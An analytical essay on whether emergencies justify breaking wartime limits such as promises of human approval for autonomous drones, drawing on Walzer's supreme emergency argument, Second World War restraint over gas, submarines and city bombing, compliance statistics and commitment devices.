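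A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that one side commits to make the other stop breaking the law. The ICRC says the law allows reprisals only under very strict conditions, and never against civilians, prisoners or the wounded. Reprisals must also be proportionate to the original violation, and *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* classes those that fail the conditions as revenge. Not every government accepts the full ban. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol that extended it to enemy civilians in general, and Britain ratified with a reservation. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* raises the practical objections that reprisals tend to hit people who were not responsible for the violation and tend to fail as enforcement.

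Under reciprocity, a state has to keep a rule only as long as its enemy does. Unlike a reprisal, it is not meant to bring the enemy back into compliance. The duty to spare civilians does not depend on reciprocity, but limits on weapons sometimes do. Many states that signed the 1925 ban on using poison gas reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. Negotiators could draft a rule on autonomous weapons with or without a reciprocity condition. A losing government would have a much easier excuse for breaking the rule if it included one.

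Supreme emergency is Walzer's term for an imminent, catastrophic threat that may justify breaking the rules of war. It is a moral argument, and no treaty recognises it. The International Court of Justice came closest to recognising it in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court found that using them would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. It said nothing similar about other weapons.

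A country's domestic emergency powers come from its constitution and statutes. The US Constitution, for example, allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during a rebellion or invasion. Such powers cannot release a government from the laws of war, because a state may not use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. But promises to keep AI-enabled weapons under human control rest mostly on national policy, so a president could withdraw one during a war without needing an exception to international law.

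### Walzer's argument

Walzer's case for an exception has five premises:

1. Civilians have a right not to be attacked, and they keep it whatever their government has done.
2. Some defeats would be catastrophes of a different order from the usual losses of war, such as territory, money or prestige.
3. Such a defeat is close.
4. No other way of fighting offers a reasonable chance of preventing it.
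5. Leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold a moral rule, but they may not sacrifice the people they govern.

He concludes that leaders in this position may attack civilians. The civilians' right still exists, so the leaders wrong them by overriding it.

Walzer's example is the British bombing of German cities. In November 1940, after a German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command received orders simply to aim at the centre of a city. Its aircraft could operate effectively only at night and could rarely find a smaller target. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes sent out had attacked their target, and that only a third of those, or about two in nine of all the planes sent, had dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Britain had no other way to strike Germany itself, and a Nazi victory seemed likely and, in his words, "immeasurably awful".

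Walzer thinks this excuse stopped applying in the summer of 1942. That July, Winston Churchill acknowledged that Soviet resistance and America's entry into the war had "rendered other possibilities open". The fourth premise was no longer true, but the raids continued until 1945, and most of the German civilians they killed died after that summer. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, argued that destroying cities would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer replies that shortening a war is a different aim from preventing a catastrophe, and that saving more lives overall does not entitle anyone to kill innocent people.

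Even the early raids are a doubtful example. The bombers could seldom find a factory, so there was reason to wonder whether they could prevent a German victory. Walzer accepts that leaders cannot know what will work, and describes them as wagering a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on terrorism presents the objection that this reasoning gives too little weight to the crime. On that view, leaders need very strong reasons to believe that killing civilians will succeed and that nothing else will. Few governments in a losing war could meet this standard.

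### Who may claim the exception

Walzer starts with the Nazi threat to all of Europe, then extends the argument, with some hesitation, to a single nation facing enslavement or extermination. He later describes the "survival and freedom" of political communities as the highest values of international society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that threats to survival and threats to freedom are very different, since a people can lose its independence and live to recover it. The philosopher Igor Primoratz would therefore allow an exception only to prevent the extermination or "ethnic cleansing" of a whole people, and the encyclopedia adds that his conditions may never have been met. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, also narrows the exception to threats of this kind. Almost any invaded state could say that its freedom was at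 stake, but the narrower test would exclude most wars.

Absolutists reject every exception. Per Bauhn argues that people are responsible for the killings they commit, but generally not for killings others commit because they refused to kill. This seems a better account of a bystander's duties than of a government's, since a government has taken on the job of protecting its people. Stephen Nathanson argues from consequences instead. He thinks an absolute ban on attacking civilians would save more lives than a ban with an exception, because "supreme emergency" is vague, leaders would apply it in their own favour, and each use would make the next easier to defend. Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker, who also judge rules by their consequences, disagree. They argue that the best set of rules would include a duty to prevent disaster, even when that means breaking another rule.

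The history of the phrase "supreme emergency" gives Nathanson some support. Churchill used it in 1939, when he wanted to lay mines in neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and Walzer himself concludes that Britain was seeking a quick victory rather than trying to avoid defeat. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, whose agents knew of the plans, invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war.

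Churchill was judging his own country's case, as any threatened leader would be. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could use the exception too. A brutal regime might sincerely believe that its defeat would destroy the nation. Walzer could answer that the regime was wrong about the facts or about what deserved to survive, but no court could settle the matter before the attack.

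The Australian philosopher Tony Coady raises a different objection, that Walzer favours states. The blog post *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception* discusses his point that Walzer is more indulgent towards governments choosing under uncertainty than towards armed groups without a state. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer, arguing that the exception is tightly limited and fits the value Walzer places on political community. But if the danger is extermination, Coady's objection is hard to answer, because stateless peoples have often been the least protected against it, and a rebel commander trying to prevent a massacre has the same reason to act as a prime minister would.

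Walzer insists that leaders who use the exception are still guilty. They are "murderers, though in a good cause", and must accept responsibility for what they did. He does not want them tried in court, but he thinks some public form of blame is necessary. His example is again Harris. After the war, the government gave peerages to other well-known commanders but not to him. Walzer would have preferred Churchill to say openly that the bombing had been wrong. Bellamy's *Supreme Emergencies and the Protection of Non-Combatants in War* discusses Brian Orend's bleaker reading, in which a supreme emergency is a "moral tragedy" and every option is wrong.

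The guilt helps to preserve the rule, because a country that admits to a crime still considers the act a crime. But it is unlikely to prevent the crime, because a leader who expects to be conquered within days will not worry much about being denied an honour years later.

### When the emergency ends

Even a justified exception could do lasting damage if it outlived the emergency. Higgs (2009) argues in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* that government power grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not back to where it would otherwise have been. He calls this a ratchet. Suppose an index of government power stands at 100 and would normally grow by 2% a year. A five-year crisis pushes it to 150, and it then falls to 120. Without the crisis, it would have reached about 110, so about half of the 20-point increase is due to the ratchet and the rest to ordinary growth.

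According to Higgs, some emergency agencies, laws and court rulings survive the crisis, and the public becomes used to a more powerful government. Officials and interest groups also keep plans ready for the next crisis. He describes the Patriot Act, which expanded American surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as mostly a collection of measures the Justice Department had long wanted. Emergency measures can last for decades. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War, according to Econlib's *Government Growth*.

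The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, took a more radical view in *Political Theology* (1922), which opens by defining the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception". Lawmakers cannot foresee every emergency or what each will require, so Schmitt concluded that someone must have the power to suspend the law, and that this person holds the real authority in the state. Weimar Germany's constitution gave the president wide emergency powers. In February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, Hitler's government used these powers to suspend civil liberties, which it never restored.

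Schmitt was right that a rule with an emergency exception depends heavily on who declares the emergency, but that person need not have unlimited power. A constitution can let one body declare an emergency and another end it, and courts can judge afterwards what officials did. These arrangements failed in Germany, but they have worked better elsewhere.

The American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) defend emergency power on more practical grounds in *Accommodating Emergencies*. They argue that courts should defer more to the executive in an emergency, because the government has to act quickly and decisive action brings greater benefits. They accept that this will lead to some violations of rights, but consider these more tolerable when the stakes are high. Their opponents want judges to apply peacetime constitutional rules, which already allow for an urgent public interest.

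Posner and Vermeule doubt the ratchet because they see no mechanism that would let power rise but stop it from falling. They attribute the growth of executive power mainly to long-term changes in technology and population, and note that individual rights may have grown too. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), they add that emergencies can bring lasting improvements, such as the abolition of slavery during the American Civil War.

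*Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) also shows that frightened legislatures do not give governments everything they request. Three days after the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible and anyone harbouring them, but refused to authorise it against terrorism and aggression in general. It also rejected a proposal to let the attorney general detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review, allowing seven days instead. In Britain, after the London bombings of 2005, Tony Blair's government failed to get the power to hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days.

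But these cases don't show how much of their new power governments later gave up. The Patriot Act's most controversial provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Vermeule records that Congress eventually made most of them permanent. Successive presidents also used the narrow 2001 authorisation for more than a decade, including against Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001.

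American law also provides one of the mechanisms that Posner and Vermeule could not find. The Cato Institute explains that Congress could originally end a national emergency by a majority vote of both houses. After a Supreme Court decision in 1983, it had to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president can therefore declare an emergency alone, but Congress may need a two-thirds vote in both houses to end it. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, adds that legislators often find it politically unattractive to undo emergency action.

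The ratchet is therefore more likely where emergency powers are easier to start than to stop. This could happen with drones even if the software let an army restore human approval as quickly as it had removed it. After a year without approvals, the army might have too few trained operators and too many drones to go back.

### A losing state and its drones

Suppose an invading army has broken through the front and is crossing a valley towards the capital. About 3,000 civilians remain in the valley. The defenders have 400 attack drones, which they have promised to use only with an operator's approval, but jamming has cut their radio links. The government believes it can stop the invaders only by letting the drones attack without that approval.

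The answer depends heavily on how well the drones recognise their targets. If they chose a civilian vehicle once in every 20 attacks during tests, the defenders should expect about 20 such mistakes from 400 drones. The number could be far higher in smoke, among fleeing families and abandoned cars. The table compares drones that can usually tell military vehicles from civilian ones with drones that cannot.

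| View | Drones that usually recognise military vehicles | Drones that cannot tell them from civilian ones |
|---|---|---|
| Military necessity | Lawful today if the commander takes precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive; unlawful if a treaty required approval | Unlawful |
| Reprisal | No help, because the aim is to stop an invasion, not a violation | No help, for the same reason |
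| Reciprocity | Could release the defender from a weapons limit that the invader had already broken | Leaves the duty to spare civilians intact |
| Walzer | No exception needed, because the drones aim at soldiers and the commander tries to spare civilians | Allows it as a last resort if defeat would be catastrophic, but the leader is guilty |
| Primoratz | No exception needed, for the same reason | Allows it only to prevent extermination or "ethnic cleansing" |
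| Absolutists | May allow it, because nobody intends to kill civilians | Forbid it |
| Emergency powers at home | Could cancel a national promise of human approval | Cannot make the attack lawful |

Using the better drones would break the government's promise but might not break the laws of war. The emergency affects the legal judgment because stopping the invasion is a large military gain to weigh against the expected civilian harm. The commander would still have to warn the villages if possible and restrict the drones to a small area, a short period and targets such as tanks. People who object to a machine choosing whom to kill would find these precautions inadequate, but the emergency makes little difference to their objection, which is to autonomous weapons in general.

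Whether an emergency justifies using the worse drones depends on what the invaders would do if they won. Under Walzer's argument, the loss of a border province would not justify it. The loss of national independence might, though Primoratz would disagree. Both would consider a credible threat of extermination a possible justification. The government would also have to show that it had no alternative, such as destroying the bridges or using drones guided by fibre-optic cable. Coady's objection also applies, because a militia defending the same villages would have as good a claim to the exception as the army.

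Posner and Vermeule's case for deference is only partly helpful. A cabinet would know more than a judge about the invasion and would have to act within hours. But their case also depends on the claim that leaders and the public share more interests in an emergency than in normal times. The people in the valley may not share the government's interest in saving the capital if doing so harms them. If the army later used the drones across the border, the civilians there would have no vote.

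The government's choices before the war matter too. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states have a duty to test such weapons rigorously before using them and to repeat some tests when conditions change. If the government had never tested its drones without operators, it would be risking the villagers' lives partly because of its own neglect. Testing would reduce the danger to civilians, but it would also give the army a working version of the weapon the government had promised not to use.

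## What happened to limits on force in past wars

Britain and Germany began the Second World War with promises not to sink merchant ships without warning, bomb civilians or use poison gas. By the end of 1940, both were sinking merchant ships on sight and bombing each other's cities. Neither used gas against the other in more than five years of fighting, although both had stockpiled it. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compares the three limits because they applied to the same two countries in the same war. The stakes were therefore the same for all three and cannot explain why only the limit on gas lasted.

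### Submarines

The London Protocol of 1936 required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and close to land or another vessel. The major powers, including Britain and Germany, accepted the rule even though a submarine had to surface to obey it, which exposed it to attack by aircraft and other ships.

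Hitler had practical reasons to obey the protocol. Unrestricted submarine attacks had helped to bring the United States into the First World War, and in 1939 he still hoped to avoid fighting Britain or America. His submarines sailed that August with orders to follow the protocol, and their commander, Karl Dönitz, repeated the order on 3 September. That evening, hours after Britain declared war, a captain named Lemp torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The evening was clear, and Lemp was close enough to see that the ship had no guns. Hitler and the head of the navy refused to believe that a German submarine had done it. Dönitz thought it quite possible, because he had trained the captains to attack merchant shipping and never miss a chance. They had received instructions on the protocol only on the eve of war.

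Britain took the sinking for a deliberate violation and introduced countermeasures, some of which broke the spirit of the protocol. German officers then cited the countermeasures as a reason to drop the rules, and by October 1939 Germany had largely dropped them against British shipping. A German naval staff memo of 22 September had suggested letting captains sink darkened ships if they logged that they had mistaken them for warships. Dönitz testified after the war that the navy never forwarded the memo, though one of his biographers says the practice was official policy.

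British captains were more careful at first. On 12 December 1939, the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* and surfaced to order it to stop, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The submarine's captain reported that he had considered himself bound by international law. Britain began unrestricted attacks in the spring of 1940.

Hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the US chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The historian Joel Holwitt argues in *Execute against Japan* (2009) that senior naval officers had settled on this policy earlier that year. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost. When the Nuremberg tribunal sentenced Dönitz in 1946, it did not count his breaches of the submarine rules against him, partly because Admiral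 Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States also waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific.

### City bombing

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments involved to declare that they would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same. The table shows how the agreement broke down.

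| Date | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 1939 | Germany bombs Warsaw, which is under siege | German commanders |
| 11–12 May 1940 | British bombers attack Mönchengladbach | Unclear; possibly Bomber Command on its own authority |
| 14 May 1940 | Germany bombs Rotterdam during talks on the city's surrender | German commanders |
| 15 May 1940 | Britain approves a bombing offensive against Germany | The War Cabinet |
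| 24 August 1940 | Twelve German bombers miss their targets and hit London | Nobody; the crews had overshot |
| 25 August 1940 | Britain sends about 100 bombers to Berlin | Winston Churchill |
| 7 September 1940 | Germany begins the Blitz on London | Hitler |
| 14 February 1942 | Bomber Command receives orders to concentrate on civilian morale | The Air Ministry |
| 9–10 March 1945 | The United States burns much of Tokyo, killing at least 80,000 people | General Curtis LeMay |

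Historians still argue over whether Warsaw and Rotterdam were "defended" cities, which the promise did not cover. The exception suited the attacker, who could decide which cities counted as defended.

Germany did not retaliate for the British raids of May 1940. According to Legro, Hitler reportedly thought that someone had lost his head or that the air force had acted without orders. Churchill did retaliate after German bombers accidentally hit London on 24 August, in a raid that killed four people and was too small to look like a planned attack on the city. He had been considering a raid on Berlin since July, with 1 September as a planning date, and the accident gave him a reason to go ahead. Legro grants that he may not have realised it was an accident.

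The two forces also treated their errors differently. Hitler was furious about the London raid and had the bomber crews sent to the infantry, while Lemp got only a mild rebuke for sinking the *Athenia*.

### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its possession. Britain and Germany confirmed in 1939 that they would not use it first, and then each prepared for the other to break its word. Either could have claimed on several occasions that this had happened. In September 1939, Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge at Jasło and killed several Germans. The German army assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. When the German foreign ministry wanted to use the incident for propaganda, General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped it. In the summer of 1941, German officers received five reports of Soviet gas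 attacks and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the army conceded only that the enemy might have dropped a single bomb.

British commanders were equally reluctant to acknowledge gas attacks. They played down Japanese attacks in China, and in 1940 the War Office decided not to publicise any Italian use of gas in Ethiopia. On 2 December 1943, German aircraft hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in Bari harbour. The raid and the contamination that followed killed soldiers and about 1,000 civilians, and the Allies censored the medical reports.

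Some leaders did want to use gas. In June 1940, General John Dill proposed spraying it on German troops if they landed in England, and Churchill supported the plan, which would have broken Britain's promise. Germany never invaded, so nobody knows whether the limit would have survived a landing. In July 1944, as German flying bombs fell on London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study a gas attack on Germany. He pointed out that bombing cities had once been forbidden too, and called the difference "simply a question of fashion". The chiefs advised against it, and the air force in particular did not want gas to displace its ordinary bombs.

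Restraint in Europe also covered only battle between armies that could reply in kind. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and the Nazi government murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its death camps.

### Why the limit on gas lasted

Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. The German submarine force prized attacks on trade, while the Royal Navy looked down on them. The Royal Air Force had built its identity on bombing an enemy's industry and morale, but the German air force mainly supported the army. Both armies disliked gas because it slowed their movements and gave civilian chemists a say in operations. A service that likes a weapon will interpret an accident involving it as an enemy attack, while a service that dislikes the weapon will accept that the event was accidental.

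In Legro's table, culture correctly predicts all seven outcomes he studies. The standard theory that armed forces favour escalation gets three right. Theories based on the confusion of battle and on fear of a surprise attack each get two right out of six clear predictions. Culture's record is impressive, but seven outcomes from two countries is a small sample, and Legro inferred the cultures from much of the same history he was explaining. The American submarine order fits less well. The US Navy, as Legro notes, had also neglected submarine attacks on trade between the wars, yet it adopted them on its first day at war. Culture may better explain how a service reacts to an ambiguous incident than what it does when breaking a limit offers a large advantage.

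Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on fear of retaliation. They think it held Hitler back from bombing British cities early in the war. This explanation also fits the history of gas, since Italy and Japan used gas against people who could not retaliate with it. Germany had nerve agents that its enemies lacked, but an adviser told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. Submarine warfare fits as well, because the British surface fleet soon cleared much of Germany's trade from the seas, so Germany had little left to lose to British submarines.

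City bombing is evidence against the idea that fear of retaliation kept limits in place. Britain and Germany could both retaliate, and the limit on bombing cities broke down through retaliation. A threat to respond in kind deters a government that wants to keep the limit, but it also commits the government that made the threat to escalate if the other side breaks the limit by mistake. Fear of retaliation also explains little about the last weeks of the war, when Hitler's government was about to fall and still did not use gas.

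Battlefield usefulness is a simpler explanation. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Gas suited trench warfare better than the fast advances that Germany planned, while submarines were Germany's best means of cutting Britain's supplies. But even the threat of gas is useful, CNAS points out, because it makes an enemy fight in masks, which restrict vision and breathing and make it harder to aim. Commanders also judged usefulness partly by what they already believed. British air force intelligence reported, on little evidence, that bombing was having a large effect on German morale, and the chiefs of staff rejected gas in favour of a bombing campaign that was not working as planned.

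Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) argues that neither usefulness nor deterrence is enough to explain why states refrained from using gas. Governments have objected to many new weapons and then got used to them. Gas was unusual because the Hague conference of 1899 banned gas shells before armies had used them on any scale, and later treaties continued to treat gas as a separate category. Officials therefore treated even a small use as a grave political decision. Legro notes that American soldiers burned Japanese troops alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered it illegitimate to use gas for the same task. The example supports Price's argument, though Legro uses it to show how little logic there is in such a stigma.

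Nina Tannenwald made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in a 1999 article and in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She compared American decisions on Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. The taboo on using nuclear weapons hardly existed in 1945. By 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were complaining about it and wanted to destroy it, which is good evidence that they felt constrained by it. Fear of direct nuclear retaliation does not explain American restraint in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf well, because North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. But morality may not have been decisive, because American leaders also worried about allies, about Soviet or Chinese intervention and about wasting a small arsenal on poor targets.

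These explanations are hard to separate. Gas was clearly banned, most generals thought it had little military value, and the enemy could retaliate with it. A written treaty limited submarine warfare, but obeying it put crews in danger. The limit on bombing left room for argument about whether nearly every raid broke it. No European case from this war shows stigma alone restraining an army that badly wanted to use a weapon and had no retaliation to fear.

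### What the statistical studies found

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed interstate wars between 1816 and 2003 to find out when states deliberately attack civilians. The two circumstances that stood out were desperation in a long war of attrition, when a government wants both to win and to reduce its own losses, and an intention to annex land, which gives an invader a reason to remove the people living on it. Downes supports the desperation argument with a case study of Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which aimed to starve the country into giving in.

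*Restraint or Propellant*, a later article by Downes, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants, and that they killed more civilians when fighting wars of attrition. One reason may be that elected leaders answer to voters whose relatives are in the army. *Victims of War*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of his book on the subject, suggests that the Allies' belief in popular government also gave them a reason to attack civilians, because in both world wars they hoped that hunger or bombing would turn the German people against their rulers.

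Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, tested the effect of treaties using all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states which had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than states which had not. This was also true of democratic signatories, and of wars in which both sides had signed. They found more killing in wars of attrition, as Downes did, and also in long wars, campaigns against insurgents and wars for expansive aims. Unlike Downes, they found no effect of democracy. The difference may come from what each study counts, because a few very large bombing campaigns matter more in a test of who kills over 50,000 people than in a comparison that includes smaller killings.

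James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) is more encouraging about treaties. It covers 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991 and scores each side's compliance separately for different kinds of rules, such as those on gas, prisoners and the treatment of civilians. Morrow found that each side's conduct closely tracked its enemy's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were somewhat more likely to keep complying after the other side broke the rules. But Lamberth and Scharre report that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

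The two studies can both be right, although one found that treaties have an effect and the other did not. Suppose that states without a treaty attack civilians in half of their wars, whatever the enemy does, and that a treaty makes each side copy the other, so that both attack civilians in half of the wars and neither does in the rest. The average number of attacks is the same with or without the treaty, so a study comparing averages would find no effect. A study of how each side responds to the other would find a strong effect. This second result matters more to a government deciding what to do, because it means that the government's own restraint can affect the enemy's.

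The studies also measured different things. Valentino and colleagues counted civilian deaths. In Morrow's data, the protection of civilians was among the rules that states followed least, while the ban on gas was among those they followed most. Morrow attributes this partly to how much control governments have over violations. A government decides whether to release gas, but any frightened or angry soldier can shoot a civilian, and the enemy may not be able to tell whether the soldier had orders.

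This evidence is observational. States choose which treaties to ratify and may choose those they already expect to keep. Almost every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, which leaves few outsiders to compare with recent members. Researchers must also judge from incomplete records whether an attack was intentional. In *New Statistics on Civilian Targeting*, Carpenter criticised another dataset for confusing indiscriminate attacks, which are illegal, with collateral damage, which may be legal.

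Outside pressure may restrain states when treaties alone do not. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that states at war are more likely to spare civilians when they expect other countries, particularly democracies, to punish violations. This could explain why a treaty restrains armies in one war and not in another, if some armies depend on foreign help and others do not.

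### Would voters object?

Leaders might keep a limit because their own citizens would not forgive them for breaking it. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this for nuclear weapons in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked a sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear weapons. When each had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. Those who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies, which is closer to fear of retaliation than to a taboo.

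In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked respondents to imagine a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians. When it would kill 2 million, 48% still preferred it, and about 60% said they would approve if the president used it.

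*Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, found substantial support for nuclear strikes in Britain, France and Israel as well as the United States. But *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), by Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, repeated the Iran experiment with added questions about law and ethics. Most respondents thought it wrong to target civilians, and support for the strike fell when they had to consider that question first. The original scenario gave people a choice between American soldiers and Iranian civilians, and nobody in it argued that the bombing would be a crime. Some of the lawyers, generals and allies advising a real president would make that argument.

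The experiments also record what people say about an imaginary war, and the public does not choose targets. They are better evidence that voters might tolerate a violation than that they would demand one. Even tolerance would weaken a promise of human control. If jamming means that more soldiers will die when operators stay in charge of drones, a government can present the promise to voters as the same kind of trade-off, with far fewer foreign civilians at stake.

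### When restraint has held

The cases suggest six conditions under which a limit on force should last longer. Each could be tested against future wars. If limits regularly survived long wars without one of these conditions, or regularly collapsed despite it, that would be evidence that the condition doesn't help limits last.

| Condition | Gas | City bombing | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy can reply in kind and do serious harm | Yes | Yes, but the limit failed | Much less for Germany than for Britain |
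| Breaking the limit offers little military advantage | Mostly | No, or so commanders believed | No |
| The armed forces prefer other ways of fighting | Yes | In Germany, not in Britain | In Britain, not in Germany |
| The rule is a simple ban | Yes | No, "defended" cities were exempt | No, it set conditions for each attack |
| Crews can obey without much danger or error | Yes | No, they often missed at night | No, they had to surface |
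| Each side can see what the other did | Usually | Yes, but not whether it was deliberate | Yes, but not whether it was deliberate |

Autonomous weapons are hard to limit because of their military advantage, which armies would want most under heavy jamming, when remotely controlled weapons can lose contact with their operators. Fibre-optic control cables reduce that advantage, but only within the cable's length.

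The threat of retaliation deters the use of autonomous drones less than it deterred the use of gas. Russia and Ukraine can each respond to autonomous drones with their own, but an army that stops requiring human approval in response also makes its drones more useful, so it may welcome the excuse. The threat would be stronger if autonomous drones killed many civilians on both sides. A state fighting a militia that has no such drones would not have to fear retaliation in kind.

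A simple ban is possible in principle. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They cite the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, although several European states have since left the landmine treaty. But a complete ban on autonomous weapons would include the guns that defend warships against missiles, and navies will not give up those guns. Exempting them would bring back arguments like the one about defended cities, and a promise of "appropriate" human judgment is even vaguer than a ban with exemptions.

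Limits on force could be easier to enforce in software than they were with submarine captains. A drone programmed to fly home when it loses contact will do so unless it malfunctions, while fear or ambition could lead a captain to disobey. If Morrow is right that states keep rules better when the high command makes the decision, this is an advantage over most earlier limits. But one order can remove the limit from the whole force, and a recognition error could cause mistaken attacks like the London raid of 1940 in dozens of places at once.

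Gas left blisters, but outsiders will seldom be able to tell whether a person approved a drone attack. This makes it safer to secretly break a limit that requires human approval. It could also keep accidental violations from ending the limit, because a government would not retaliate for a violation it could not see. The limit on gas survived partly because commanders on both sides did not want a gas war and chose to overlook evidence of enemy violations. Generals who wanted to remove human control from their own drones could use the uncertainty to claim that the enemy had already done so.

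The three cases come from the same war, so they cannot show whether the type of war matters. The statistical studies suggest it does, and their finding on attrition is discouraging for Ukraine, where both sides have fought a war of attrition for years. Ukraine's dependence on foreign weapons gives its suppliers some influence over how it fights, while Russia depends less on governments that would object to how it fights.

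A government has the most control over its armed forces' preferences, provided it starts shaping them before the war. Legro recommends that civilian experts review operational plans and question their assumptions, but admits that outsiders who spend four years in Washington have trouble getting even direct orders obeyed. For drones, such a review would cover what operators practise doing if the link fails and which officers win promotion. Hitler gave his submarines clear written orders in 1939, but Dönitz had a better idea of what the captains would do.

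## Binding a government before the emergency comes

Hitler's 1939 orders to his submarine captains lasted only as long as he saw an advantage in them. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that makes a promise hard to break or penalizes breaking it. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The plan works because the crew control the rope and have wax in their ears.

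Governments rarely have anyone who will hold them to a commitment as reliably as Ulysses' crew kept him tied to the mast. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to analyse self-restraint in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he conceded that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, not themselves. A president who restricts autonomous weapons mostly binds successors and future generals, who never asked for the restriction. If an emergency can ever justify breaking a rule, they may sometimes be right to want it lifted.

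A commitment device does not have to reveal what a government wants, as a costly signal does. It only has to make breaking the promise less attractive, and a delay can be enough. Suppose that letting drones attack alone is worth 1 unit a week to an army at war, and that leaving the agreement costs 2 units in lost goodwill. A government that waits until it is legally free to act gains

(weeks of war − weeks of delay) × 1 − 2

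In a ten-week war, a government gains almost 8 weeks if it can leave the rule overnight, but a six-month notice period would outlast the war. The war in Ukraine had lasted about 250 weeks by December 2026, so a government that gave six months' notice at the start would have waited 26 weeks and still gained 222. Notice periods can therefore restrain a government in a short war, but in a long one the rule has to hold until the fighting stops. A government can also break the rule without waiting, so the consequences of an open violation have to outweigh what it would gain by acting early.

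The table ranks six devices roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Device | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Executive policy | The president or defence secretary | A day |
| Technical lock held by the weapon's owner | The army's own engineers | Hours to weeks |
| Supplier contract | The government, by changing suppliers, or the firm, by changing its terms | Days to end it, months to replace the product |
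| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without the president | Days if they agree, years if they do not |
| Treaty with a wartime clause | The government, by giving notice | Six months or a year in peacetime, but not until the war ends if it is already fighting |
| Technical lock held by several parties | Enough of the keyholders acting together | As fast as they agree, or as long as it takes to replace the hardware |

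Ranking these devices only by who can undo them would change the order. American presidents have left several arms control treaties without asking Congress, including the INF Treaty in 2019, but they cannot repeal a statute on their own.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 does not ban any kind of weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters so when the current version came out in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense. Lawfare describes a widespread belief, inside and outside the Pentagon, that the directive bans certain kinds of weapon.

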